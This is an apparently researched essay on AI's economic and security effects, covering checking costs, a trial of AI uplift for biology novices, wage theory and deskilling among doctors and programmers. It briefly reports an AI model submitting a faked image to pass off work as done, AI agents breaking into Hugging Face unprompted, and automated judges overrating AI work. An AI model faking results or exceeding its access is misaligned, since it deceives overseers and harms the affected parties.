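If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. The same reasoning could explain why software releases rose less than coding, which increased by 180 per cent, to 2.8 times its earlier level. If, for illustration, coding were 36 per cent of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent.

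Checking AI output is a large part of the work still left to people. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a quick test can identify its successes, but nearly useless if checking takes as long as doing the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In one Remote Labor Index project, an OpenAI model submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and only an evaluator who opened the 3D model itself could see the deception.

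AI can't yet take over this checking reliably. When the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges, the judges rated one model's work nearly three times too highly and another's about two and a half times too highly, according to Xinzhiyuan. Developers can also train models more easily on work that is easy to check, because they can reward correct answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. So AI improves fastest at the work that is easiest to test, and its average test score can overstate how well it does other work.

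Other work is limited by slow physical processes. Cells take days to grow, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, however quickly an AI agent wrote the code. Studies of whether AI helps novices in biology laboratories test such physical limits more directly than any computer task can.

The need for permission also slows the replacement of human work. An agent may be able to pay an invoice or change a hospital's records, but someone has to give it access and answer for the result. The break-in at Hugging Face gave firms good reason to hesitate over granting that access. At OpenAI, staff time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the break-in. So AI has also created new intellectual work for people, at least for now.

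These obstacles will not all last. Developers are trying to build better automated judges, and employers can grant permission quickly. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* remarks that small gaps in AI's abilities create large needs for humans, "at least for now". When only checking or permission holds up a process, removing that obstacle can change output suddenly, so slow growth in output today is weak evidence about how fast it will grow later.

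### Measurements that would show general substitution

Higher scores on existing tests would not settle whether AI can replace people generally. Several other measurements would be more informative:

- Reliability on all the work that reaches a department, including vague and impossible requests, with success rates of 95 or 99 per cent instead of 50.
- The hours that people spend instructing, checking and repairing AI's work for each finished product. With general substitution these would fall towards zero, while under partial substitution they might rise.
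- Output that customers pay for at firms that have cut their staff, compared with similar firms that have not. A firm that lays people off and then produces less has saved money without replacing them.
- The pace of AI research when a company keeps its compute constant and reduces the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of related figures that AI companies could measure and share.
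- How long new kinds of work stay with people. If firms gave newly created jobs to AI from the start, and people who lost office work could find no comparable employment in other fields, that would be the strongest evidence that AI is a substitute for labour in general.

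## Whether scarce expertise still stands between people and weapons

Building a nuclear or biological weapon takes materials, equipment and people who know how to use them. The dual-use model's third assumption is that causing harm takes physical things or scarce skill. Pathogens are much harder to guard than plutonium, so for biological weapons this assumption depends largely on skill. AI that does a specialist's work could make that skill much less scarce. The size of the effect depends on how well AI can teach the skill to a beginner in a laboratory.

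### What a blueprint leaves out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to study how skills that never get into documents affected the spread of the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send to strangers, from tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Riding a bicycle is the familiar example of tacit knowledge, since most people who can ride could not explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

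The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be the easy part. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, recounts that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

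These delays reflect more than missing skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, which the Soviet Union did after a ruinous war. The interviews with designers are more relevant to AI. By the 1990s American designers were using programs of up to a million lines, which contained much of what anyone could state explicitly about a nuclear explosion. The designers, of whom no more than a few dozen were fully experienced, insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. They had some interest in saying so, but the laboratories did continue to depend on them. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if such people retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a later generation would have to relearn the craft. They accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might still put together a crude device fairly quickly.

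### Programmes with money and scientists

Biological weapons are a harder test of the idea, because the raw materials are much easier to get. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, compares the bioweapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and spent two years on fieldwork in Kazakhstan. None of the five programmes achieved as much as its budget might have suggested.

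The Soviet scientists had money, buildings and a long national tradition of research in the relevant fields. But secrecy often kept them from talking even to colleagues in their own laboratories, and KGB officers reported on their progress. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of the book, describes scientists who falsified results under pressure or followed orders they knew would lead to failure. Their success rate improved when the government let them communicate more freely.

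Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) write in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a collection of reviews of the same book, that the other programmes failed in different ways. American officials repeatedly reorganised their programme and coordinated it badly, and in almost three decades it never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Iraq's rulers replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of its skill when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Documents could not make up for such losses. For example, the published account of one much-debated bird flu experiment filled only eight pages, although a large team had spent ten years on preparation and four on research.

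The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by the book's account Soviet scientists did not start large-scale tests of an anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. An army needs a weapon that it can aim and that spares its own troops, but a terrorist may not. So the five histories are good evidence that lack of skill and bad organisation hold back military programmes, but weaker evidence that they would prevent a massacre. Hymans still dismisses the lone terrorist with a basement laboratory as a Hollywood fantasy.

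Bad organisation did so much damage because no one person knew enough. Specialists had to learn from one another, which is harder when a programme is hidden, as Ouagrham-Gormley explains in a 2012 article. If AI could provide most of a specialist's help, someone using it would have fewer colleagues to recruit, manage and keep quiet. AI might therefore weaken the organisational barrier as well as ease the shortage of skill.

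### Information, troubleshooting and hands

Amodei argues that people have been safe partly because ability and motive rarely go together. Anyone able to release a plague is probably a highly educated biologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who might want to do it usually lacks the skill and discipline. One exception he mentions is Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei fears that AI would give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint.

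A specialist on the team explains what to do, troubleshoots when something goes wrong, and does hands-on work. AI could replace these contributions to very different extents.

Information is the easiest to replace and probably the least important. Amodei argues that by the end of 2023 language models were adding to what Google could provide for some steps, and that sceptics who said search engines already provided the information were never entirely right. But the Soviet designers had more information than any chatbot would have given them, and they still took years to use it.

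Amodei worries more about troubleshooting. He compares it to technical support, in which someone who understands computers talks a customer through a repair, except that the process would last for weeks or months. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, following the sociologist Harry Collins, divides specialists' tacit knowledge into skills that people could put into words but discover only by working together, and skills too complex or unconscious to describe. A printed protocol doesn't help much with either kind, but a beginner who describes a failed experiment to an AI system, or sends it a photograph, might learn many skills of the first kind.

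Chatbots cannot do the physical work of making a weapon, so the user has to practise until they can do it correctly or find a machine to do it. Automated laboratories may eventually do more of this work, but somebody will still have to own, stock and maintain them.

By January 2024 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had considered AI and was not persuaded that it removed the barrier. In George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, new tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create. That was true of the weapons designers' software. AI differs in one respect, because a confused user can ask it for help in using it. Researchers can test whether beginners ask the right questions and notice when the answers are wrong.

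### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They wanted to measure uplift, or how much more a person achieves with a tool than without it. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and AI.

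Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Staff taught them safety and the basics of using AI but nothing about the experiments. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

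The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and the virus. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed most useful for keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent of its users succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 per cent succeeded. The difference in success rates on that task fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

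Too few people finished for the main result to rule out much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a much larger average effect is unlikely for these models.

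People with AI began tasks more readily and got further through them. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. They also ordered their first materials sooner. But they could not tell which of the AI's information to trust, and in the DNA task the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, so they were no better at ordering the right materials.

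Troubleshooting with the AI seems to have helped less than Amodei's comparison with technical support suggests, even though participants sent it an average of 23 prompts a day. Four in ten never showed it a picture of their work, but those who sent more pictures or used AI more were not clearly more successful with the cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how a skilled person does the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

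The results are also evidence against the view that tacit knowledge passes only from person to person. Keeping cells alive depends on sterile technique and on recognising by eye whether cells are healthy, which beginners usually learn from a mentor. More than half of those without AI taught themselves in a few weeks. The experts the researchers consulted had overestimated the difficulty of this task and underestimated that of the whole sequence, so it is evidently hard to predict which skills will stop a beginner.

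The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. A more important limitation is that participants worked on tasks that had already been separated, in a laboratory that had been set up and stocked for them. Hong and colleagues say that their results do not show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. A real attacker would have to do both, so in this respect the trial was too easy. But a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks and better training in using AI.

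### What a developer has measured

Amodei gives a more alarming account of his own company's tests, saying that by mid-2025 models might already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections. In January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no special training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

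Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do. The filters that block dangerous biology account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, which suggests that the company believes its own warning, though it could still be mistaken. Before the Boston trial, most published studies with human participants had tested planning and finding information, and the laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The trial's estimate for a typical task is compatible with a doubling, but a tripling lies outside its interval, although Anthropic may have measured different things.

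The trial is also quickly becoming outdated. Within little more than a year of its end, the best AI agents went from completing almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to completing about two in five. Those projects involve no physical work, so this does not show that beginners' success in laboratories rose at the same rate. But models that make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles that participants met. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models that already make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

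Help with known agents mainly increases the number of people who could do harm, but models might also help make new ones, which would mainly increase the harm that skilled people could do. Someone already has the skill to make a known agent, and a model may have learned part of it from what they wrote. Nobody has practical experience with a weapon that does not exist yet, so even an expert team would have to experiment. Amodei's example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which natural defences might be unable to break down. Scientists who warned about it in 2024 thought that someone might create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI could shorten that time, but only AI far more capable than any available when he wrote.

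An attack also requires motive and patience. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons, or may lack the patience to follow a machine's instructions for months. About one in six of the trial's participants stopped early or missed too many sessions, even though they were being paid. Amodei answers that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and that it would take only one such group. More people may also try to make these weapons if they come to believe that AI makes it easy, whether or not it does. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

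### Germs, bombs and computer networks

So far, making a biological weapon with AI's help requires a person to do physical work with living material in a functioning laboratory. That work takes time, can fail and may attract notice, however good the AI's advice. This supports classing AI with older dual-use technologies.

But the older controls assumed that skill was scarce. Governments could vet foreign students and find civilian jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists because there were few such people and officials could identify them. If AI made their skills available to anyone, vetting more students would not make those skills scarce again.

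The loss would matter much less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because a bomb-maker would still need closely guarded uranium or plutonium. The same improvement in AI could therefore leave the third assumption true of nuclear weapons but make it false of biological ones, unless governments find better ways to control biological materials and facilities. On the trial's evidence, the assumption still held for biological weapons in mid-2025.

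Attacks on computer networks need no laboratory. Software worms have long crossed borders without anything for customs officers to seize, but a skilled person had to write them. An AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. It supplies both the information and the troubleshooting, without any manual work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did all of this without anyone asking them to. According to Amodei, AI-led attacks have already taken place on a large scale, including espionage for states.

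For cyberattacks, then, where AI has gone furthest in replacing skill, the assumption is already close to false. The only physical thing left to control is the computing power that runs the agents. Amodei still worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders who invest enough may be able to keep up. He expects attackers to have the advantage in biology, since a pathogen spreads on its own while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly.

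### A trial that would settle it

A better trial would compare four groups of beginners rather than two. All would have the internet, and the first group would have nothing else. The second would also have the best current AI agents, with safeguards off, and would be thoroughly trained in using them. The third could consult a human specialist, but only through text and photographs. The fourth would have a specialist in the room to demonstrate each technique. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show how much of the skill specialists can convey only in person.

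Participants would need several months to plan the whole project, equip the laboratory and join the steps together themselves, using a harmless virus throughout. If about 7 per cent of the beginners without help succeeded, as in 2025, the organisers would need 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Some participants should have a year or two of laboratory experience, because AI may do more for people who can recognise a bad answer. As models improve, the organisers would also have to repeat the trial with the same tasks.

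If the AI group did no better than the internet-only group, skill would still be a barrier, at least until the next generation of models. If it matched the group that consulted a specialist remotely, AI would have replaced the specialist's information and troubleshooting, and only hands-on lab practice would still be scarce. If it did as well as the group with a specialist beside them, efforts to control biological weapons could no longer rely on a shortage of skill.

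## What becomes of the value of human expertise

Nuclear and biological technology made experts more valuable. Weapons laboratories, power stations and vaccine factories hired them in large numbers, because reactors and fermenters can't do any of their operators' thinking. AI that does intellectual work competes with the people who know how to do that work. It also creates jobs for some experts, including the researchers who build it, but AI companies are trying to automate those researchers' work too.

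Expertise earns money, lets people judge the quality of work done by other people or machines, and can matter to the person who has it even if no one will pay for it. A retired surgeon earns nothing from surgery but can still spot a colleague's mistake and take pride in having been good at the job. AI could destroy one of these kinds of value and leave the others intact.

### Ten hours of work

An invented example shows how pay can rise and then collapse in the same occupation. Each job consists of ten tasks that each take a worker an hour. The worker earns $30 an hour, and customers pay $300 for the finished job. Then AI becomes able to do nine of the tasks for $4 each. The worker now does only the tenth task and completes ten jobs in the time one used to take.

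If customers kept paying $300, each job would leave $264 for that hour of human work. The price would probably soon fall, because other workers can speed up too and will compete on price. But the job still can't be finished without the tenth task, so if few people can do it and customers want more of the product, the worker will probably earn more than $30 an hour.

Then AI learns the tenth task too and can do the whole job for $40 of compute. Nobody will pay a person more than $40 for the same ten hours of work, so pay can't exceed $4 an hour.

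Highest possible hourly pay = cost of having AI do the job ÷ hours a person needs for it

The worker is as skilled as before, but the skill no longer limits how much gets done. Good wages in an occupation that AI has mostly taken over are therefore weak evidence that the occupation is safe. The cap on wages needn't be low. If chips were so scarce that a job that takes a person ten hours required $1,000 of compute, the cap would be $100 an hour, and the worker could go on earning $30 or more.

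### Which tasks go first

The example assumed that the last task was hard. If it had been easy, pay could have fallen long before AI finished learning the job, because almost anyone could have done what remained. David Autor and Neil Thompson, who study work and technology at MIT, build a theory of automation on this point in *Expertise* (2026). They argue that the effect on the remaining workers depends on whether the tasks left to them require more or less expertise than the old job did.

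*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a less technical essay by the same authors, explains the mechanism. When machines take over the simple tasks in an occupation, the remaining work is more demanding. Workers with less expertise drop out, and those who stay earn more because fewer people can do the job. When machines take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the remaining work, so wages tend to fall even though each worker produces more.

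London's black-cab drivers still spend years memorising the city's streets to get a licence. Satellite navigation has let people without that knowledge compete for passengers, even though it doesn't drive the car. Automating a task can also affect two occupations differently. Drafting a routine contract may be a paralegal's most skilled task but a senior lawyer's least skilled, so AI that drafts contracts could lower the paralegal's pay and raise the lawyer's.

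Past automation seems to fit the theory. According to MIT's summary of *Expertise*, wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed inexpert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it removed expert tasks. Job counts alone are therefore a poor guide to the value of expertise, because an occupation can grow while its most skilled members lose their advantage.

AI that let a beginner do a specialist's laboratory work would be an extreme case of automating expert tasks. Automating such tasks opens most occupations to more people, to the disadvantage of those already in them, but in weapons work it would remove a barrier, the need for expertise, that has protected everyone else.

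### When computing power sets the wage

Autor and Thompson's theory applies while people can still do some work that machines can't. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens when machines can do everything. Restrepo is a Yale economist who, with Daron Acemoglu, described how technology both displaces workers and creates new tasks for them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with compute, though using that knowledge may still cost too much for some kinds of work.

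Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, literature, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

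He then reasons roughly as follows, assuming that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit:

1. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew. Its price would climb until it was worth using compute instead.
2. Compute therefore ends up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.
3. At that point an hour of human work is worth only the compute it saves.
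4. The compute needed to replace a person stays the same while total compute grows, so wages stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of national income approaches zero.

The wage in the long run, for someone who does work that AI also does, is:

Wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replicate the person's most demanding task

People in supplementary work earn less than the compute that would replace them, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

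Restrepo argues that people have to sell their work at prices set by the economy that runs on compute. This is a response to the common claim that comparative advantage will protect human workers. David Ricardo showed that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But the two countries don't both have to specialise completely. One with enough resources will make both goods and set their relative price, and in Restrepo's argument the compute economy is that country.

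A shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a larger amount, so these results are less bad for workers than they sound. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If that were more than they now contribute to the wider economy, their leaving would raise total output, which can't happen if a competitive economy already uses everyone efficiently.

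The argument applies to workers as a group, so a particular radiologist or translator could still lose most of their income. It also depends on labour and compute being the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone had to outbid data centres for land and energy, they might not be able to live as they did before. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources too.

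Labour's share of income wouldn't necessarily collapse soon, either. Restrepo shows that it can't exceed human brains' share of all computing capacity, counting brains and computers together. He estimates that a brain can perform between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the computers' capacity. If AGI arrived with today's hardware, his formula would still allow labour to receive nearly all income. But on his figures, the computers' capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown by about the same factor since. The comparison is also crude, because a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

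How wages change during the transition matters as much as where they end up. If compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can. People whose work is still a bottleneck in production may then earn a large premium, until AI learns their last task and their pay drops at once. The ten-hour example describes this second case.

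### Work that AI might leave to people

Customers may prefer that a person provide some services, such as therapy and medicine. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He treats such preferences as extra compute that AI needs to make up for not being human.

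This is persuasive for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well. It is less persuasive for a football match or a friend's wedding speech, where the human is part of what people want, and more compute can't provide that. If people spent a growing share of their income on such things as they got richer, this work would count as a bottleneck by Restrepo's own definition, and labour's share of income needn't fall to zero. But the work would probably go to performers, hosts and carers more than to analysts.

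Physical work might also hold out. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines find some things hard that people find easy, such as moving about and handling objects. Suppose output depends on both kinds of work in this way:

Output = level of technology × (intellectual work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

If machines can never do some essential physical work, people's share of income settles at β, a number between 0 and 1, however much compute there is. With a β of 0.3, for example, they would keep 30 per cent. The exact result depends on the formula. The share could still fall to zero if intellectual work could easily replace physical work, and it could rise if intellectual work could hardly replace it at all.

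Restrepo assumes that compute can also control machines well enough to do physical work. Even if he is wrong, the money would go to people with physical skills. A shortage of electricians doesn't make an accountant's knowledge more valuable, although the accountant could retrain.

The most familiar reply is that new kinds of work emerge. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work not only adds jobs but also creates new fields of expertise that people pay extra for. They trace some of this work to local surges in demand. The MIT Stone Center describes one example, the building of factories in the United States during the Second World War, which seems to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs.

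The extra pay comes from scarcity, since few people know how to do a new job. Training more of them used to take years. An AI model that learned the job could do it in thousands of copies the next day, so the extra pay might be brief. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive two similar outcomes mathematically. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, but they collapse if human ability has a ceiling and machines reach it.

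### Who can check the machine's work

Checking AI's work could be the most valuable task left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that growth will no longer depend on the cost of automation but on the cost of human verification. On this account, if an economy expands AI work without enough people to check it, it will accumulate output that looks useful but does hidden damage.

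Restrepo could reply that checking is a task like any other and that AI will learn it. Automated judges are still unreliable, but that may change. Human checking is also worth more when mistakes take longer to come to light. Anyone can see that a chess program wins without following its reasoning. But a badly designed pension scheme can look sound for 20 years, and someone who wants to catch the mistake earlier has to understand pensions.

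If people are to supervise AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, somebody has to train the supervisors. Lawyers, doctors and programmers have mostly learned by doing simple work under people who knew more. AI can now do much of that work, and employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen behind that of their peers. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money straight away, while the shortage of experienced people appears years later and partly at other firms. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned of something similar in nuclear weapons design, where knowledge could disappear with the last people who had practised it.

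Experts might also lose skills they already have. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities, and the evidence is stronger for some kinds of loss than for others.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was automatically on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

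Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

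Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's boxes look less carefully without them. If so, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate AI's benefit, because using AI on other days has made the unaided doctors worse.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. That difference could be due to chance, but it may be a sign that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and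 the number found per examination stayed almost the same.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

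A Norwegian trial comes closest to repeating it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
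|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. This result makes it unlikely that the experienced doctors suffered a lasting loss as large as the estimated fall in Poland.

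Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps people relax while they can rely on a machine and recover when they can't. That would be reliance more than lost skill, but it would still be dangerous if the machine failed without warning. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill among the beginners, because they were gaining experience throughout and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

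Two other studies are somewhat reassuring. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better, though the sample was very small and they were not randomly assigned to their training. Still, the combined evidence suggests that AI can weaken an expert's attention but doesn't yet show that the underlying skill disappears.

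### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

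Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15 per cent of the marks (17 per cent according to the paper). They weren't significantly faster either, since some spent many minutes composing questions. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users also scored lower, but they finished sooner. The gap in the main study was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that someone checking AI's code would need most. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

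How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
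| Had AI do everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly check and repair the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own method, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. But the figures suggest that AI prevents learning mainly when people use it instead of thinking for themselves.

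The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, so it can't show how good these programmers would be after a year. Shen and Tamkin think newer AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user, would probably harm learning more. Both were working with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools, although this result doesn't favour its products.

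Research outside the laboratory points in the same direction without proving the cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer groups of learners practise in ways consistent with using AI, but does not claim that AI caused the change. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. Exams differ from assignments in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure lost learning.

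The simple remedy of making beginners practise without AI is hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

If people lose the ability to check AI because they use it at work every day, the harm comes from ordinary, lawful use. The dual-use model leaves out this kind of harm, as it leaves out antibiotic resistance. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic in much the same way, but they seldom make mistakes that users need arithmetic to find.

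### Chess after the computers won

Sasha Mudd, a philosopher who writes for Prospect, thinks people would lose something by giving up learning, even if AI did all useful work, checked itself reliably and left everyone with enough money. She argues that people value AI for its results, but value human intelligence partly for the effort of acquiring it, which teaches patience with frustration, openness to evidence and the ability to think for oneself. This is a good reason to keep studying however capable AI becomes, but it doesn't show that an expert's work would still be an achievement when a machine could do it better in a second.

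In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher worries that automation cuts the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. A researcher who presses a button and receives a cure has not achieved much, even if the cure is wonderful. Danaher suggests that people could find achievement in games, where they accept avoidable obstacles and try to overcome them with skill.

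Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Even exercise loses its practical point if a pill keeps people fit. Bostrom thinks life there could still be very good, because people could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and take on purposes that require their own effort. For example, someone who has promised a friend to learn a song can't keep the promise by playing a recording.

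Chess is an obvious place to test these ideas because computers have been beating world champions since the 1990s, and a modern phone can defeat any living player. Millions of people still play online, spectators follow human champions, and tournaments treat a player's secret use of a computer as cheating. Players have also improved by training with chess programs.

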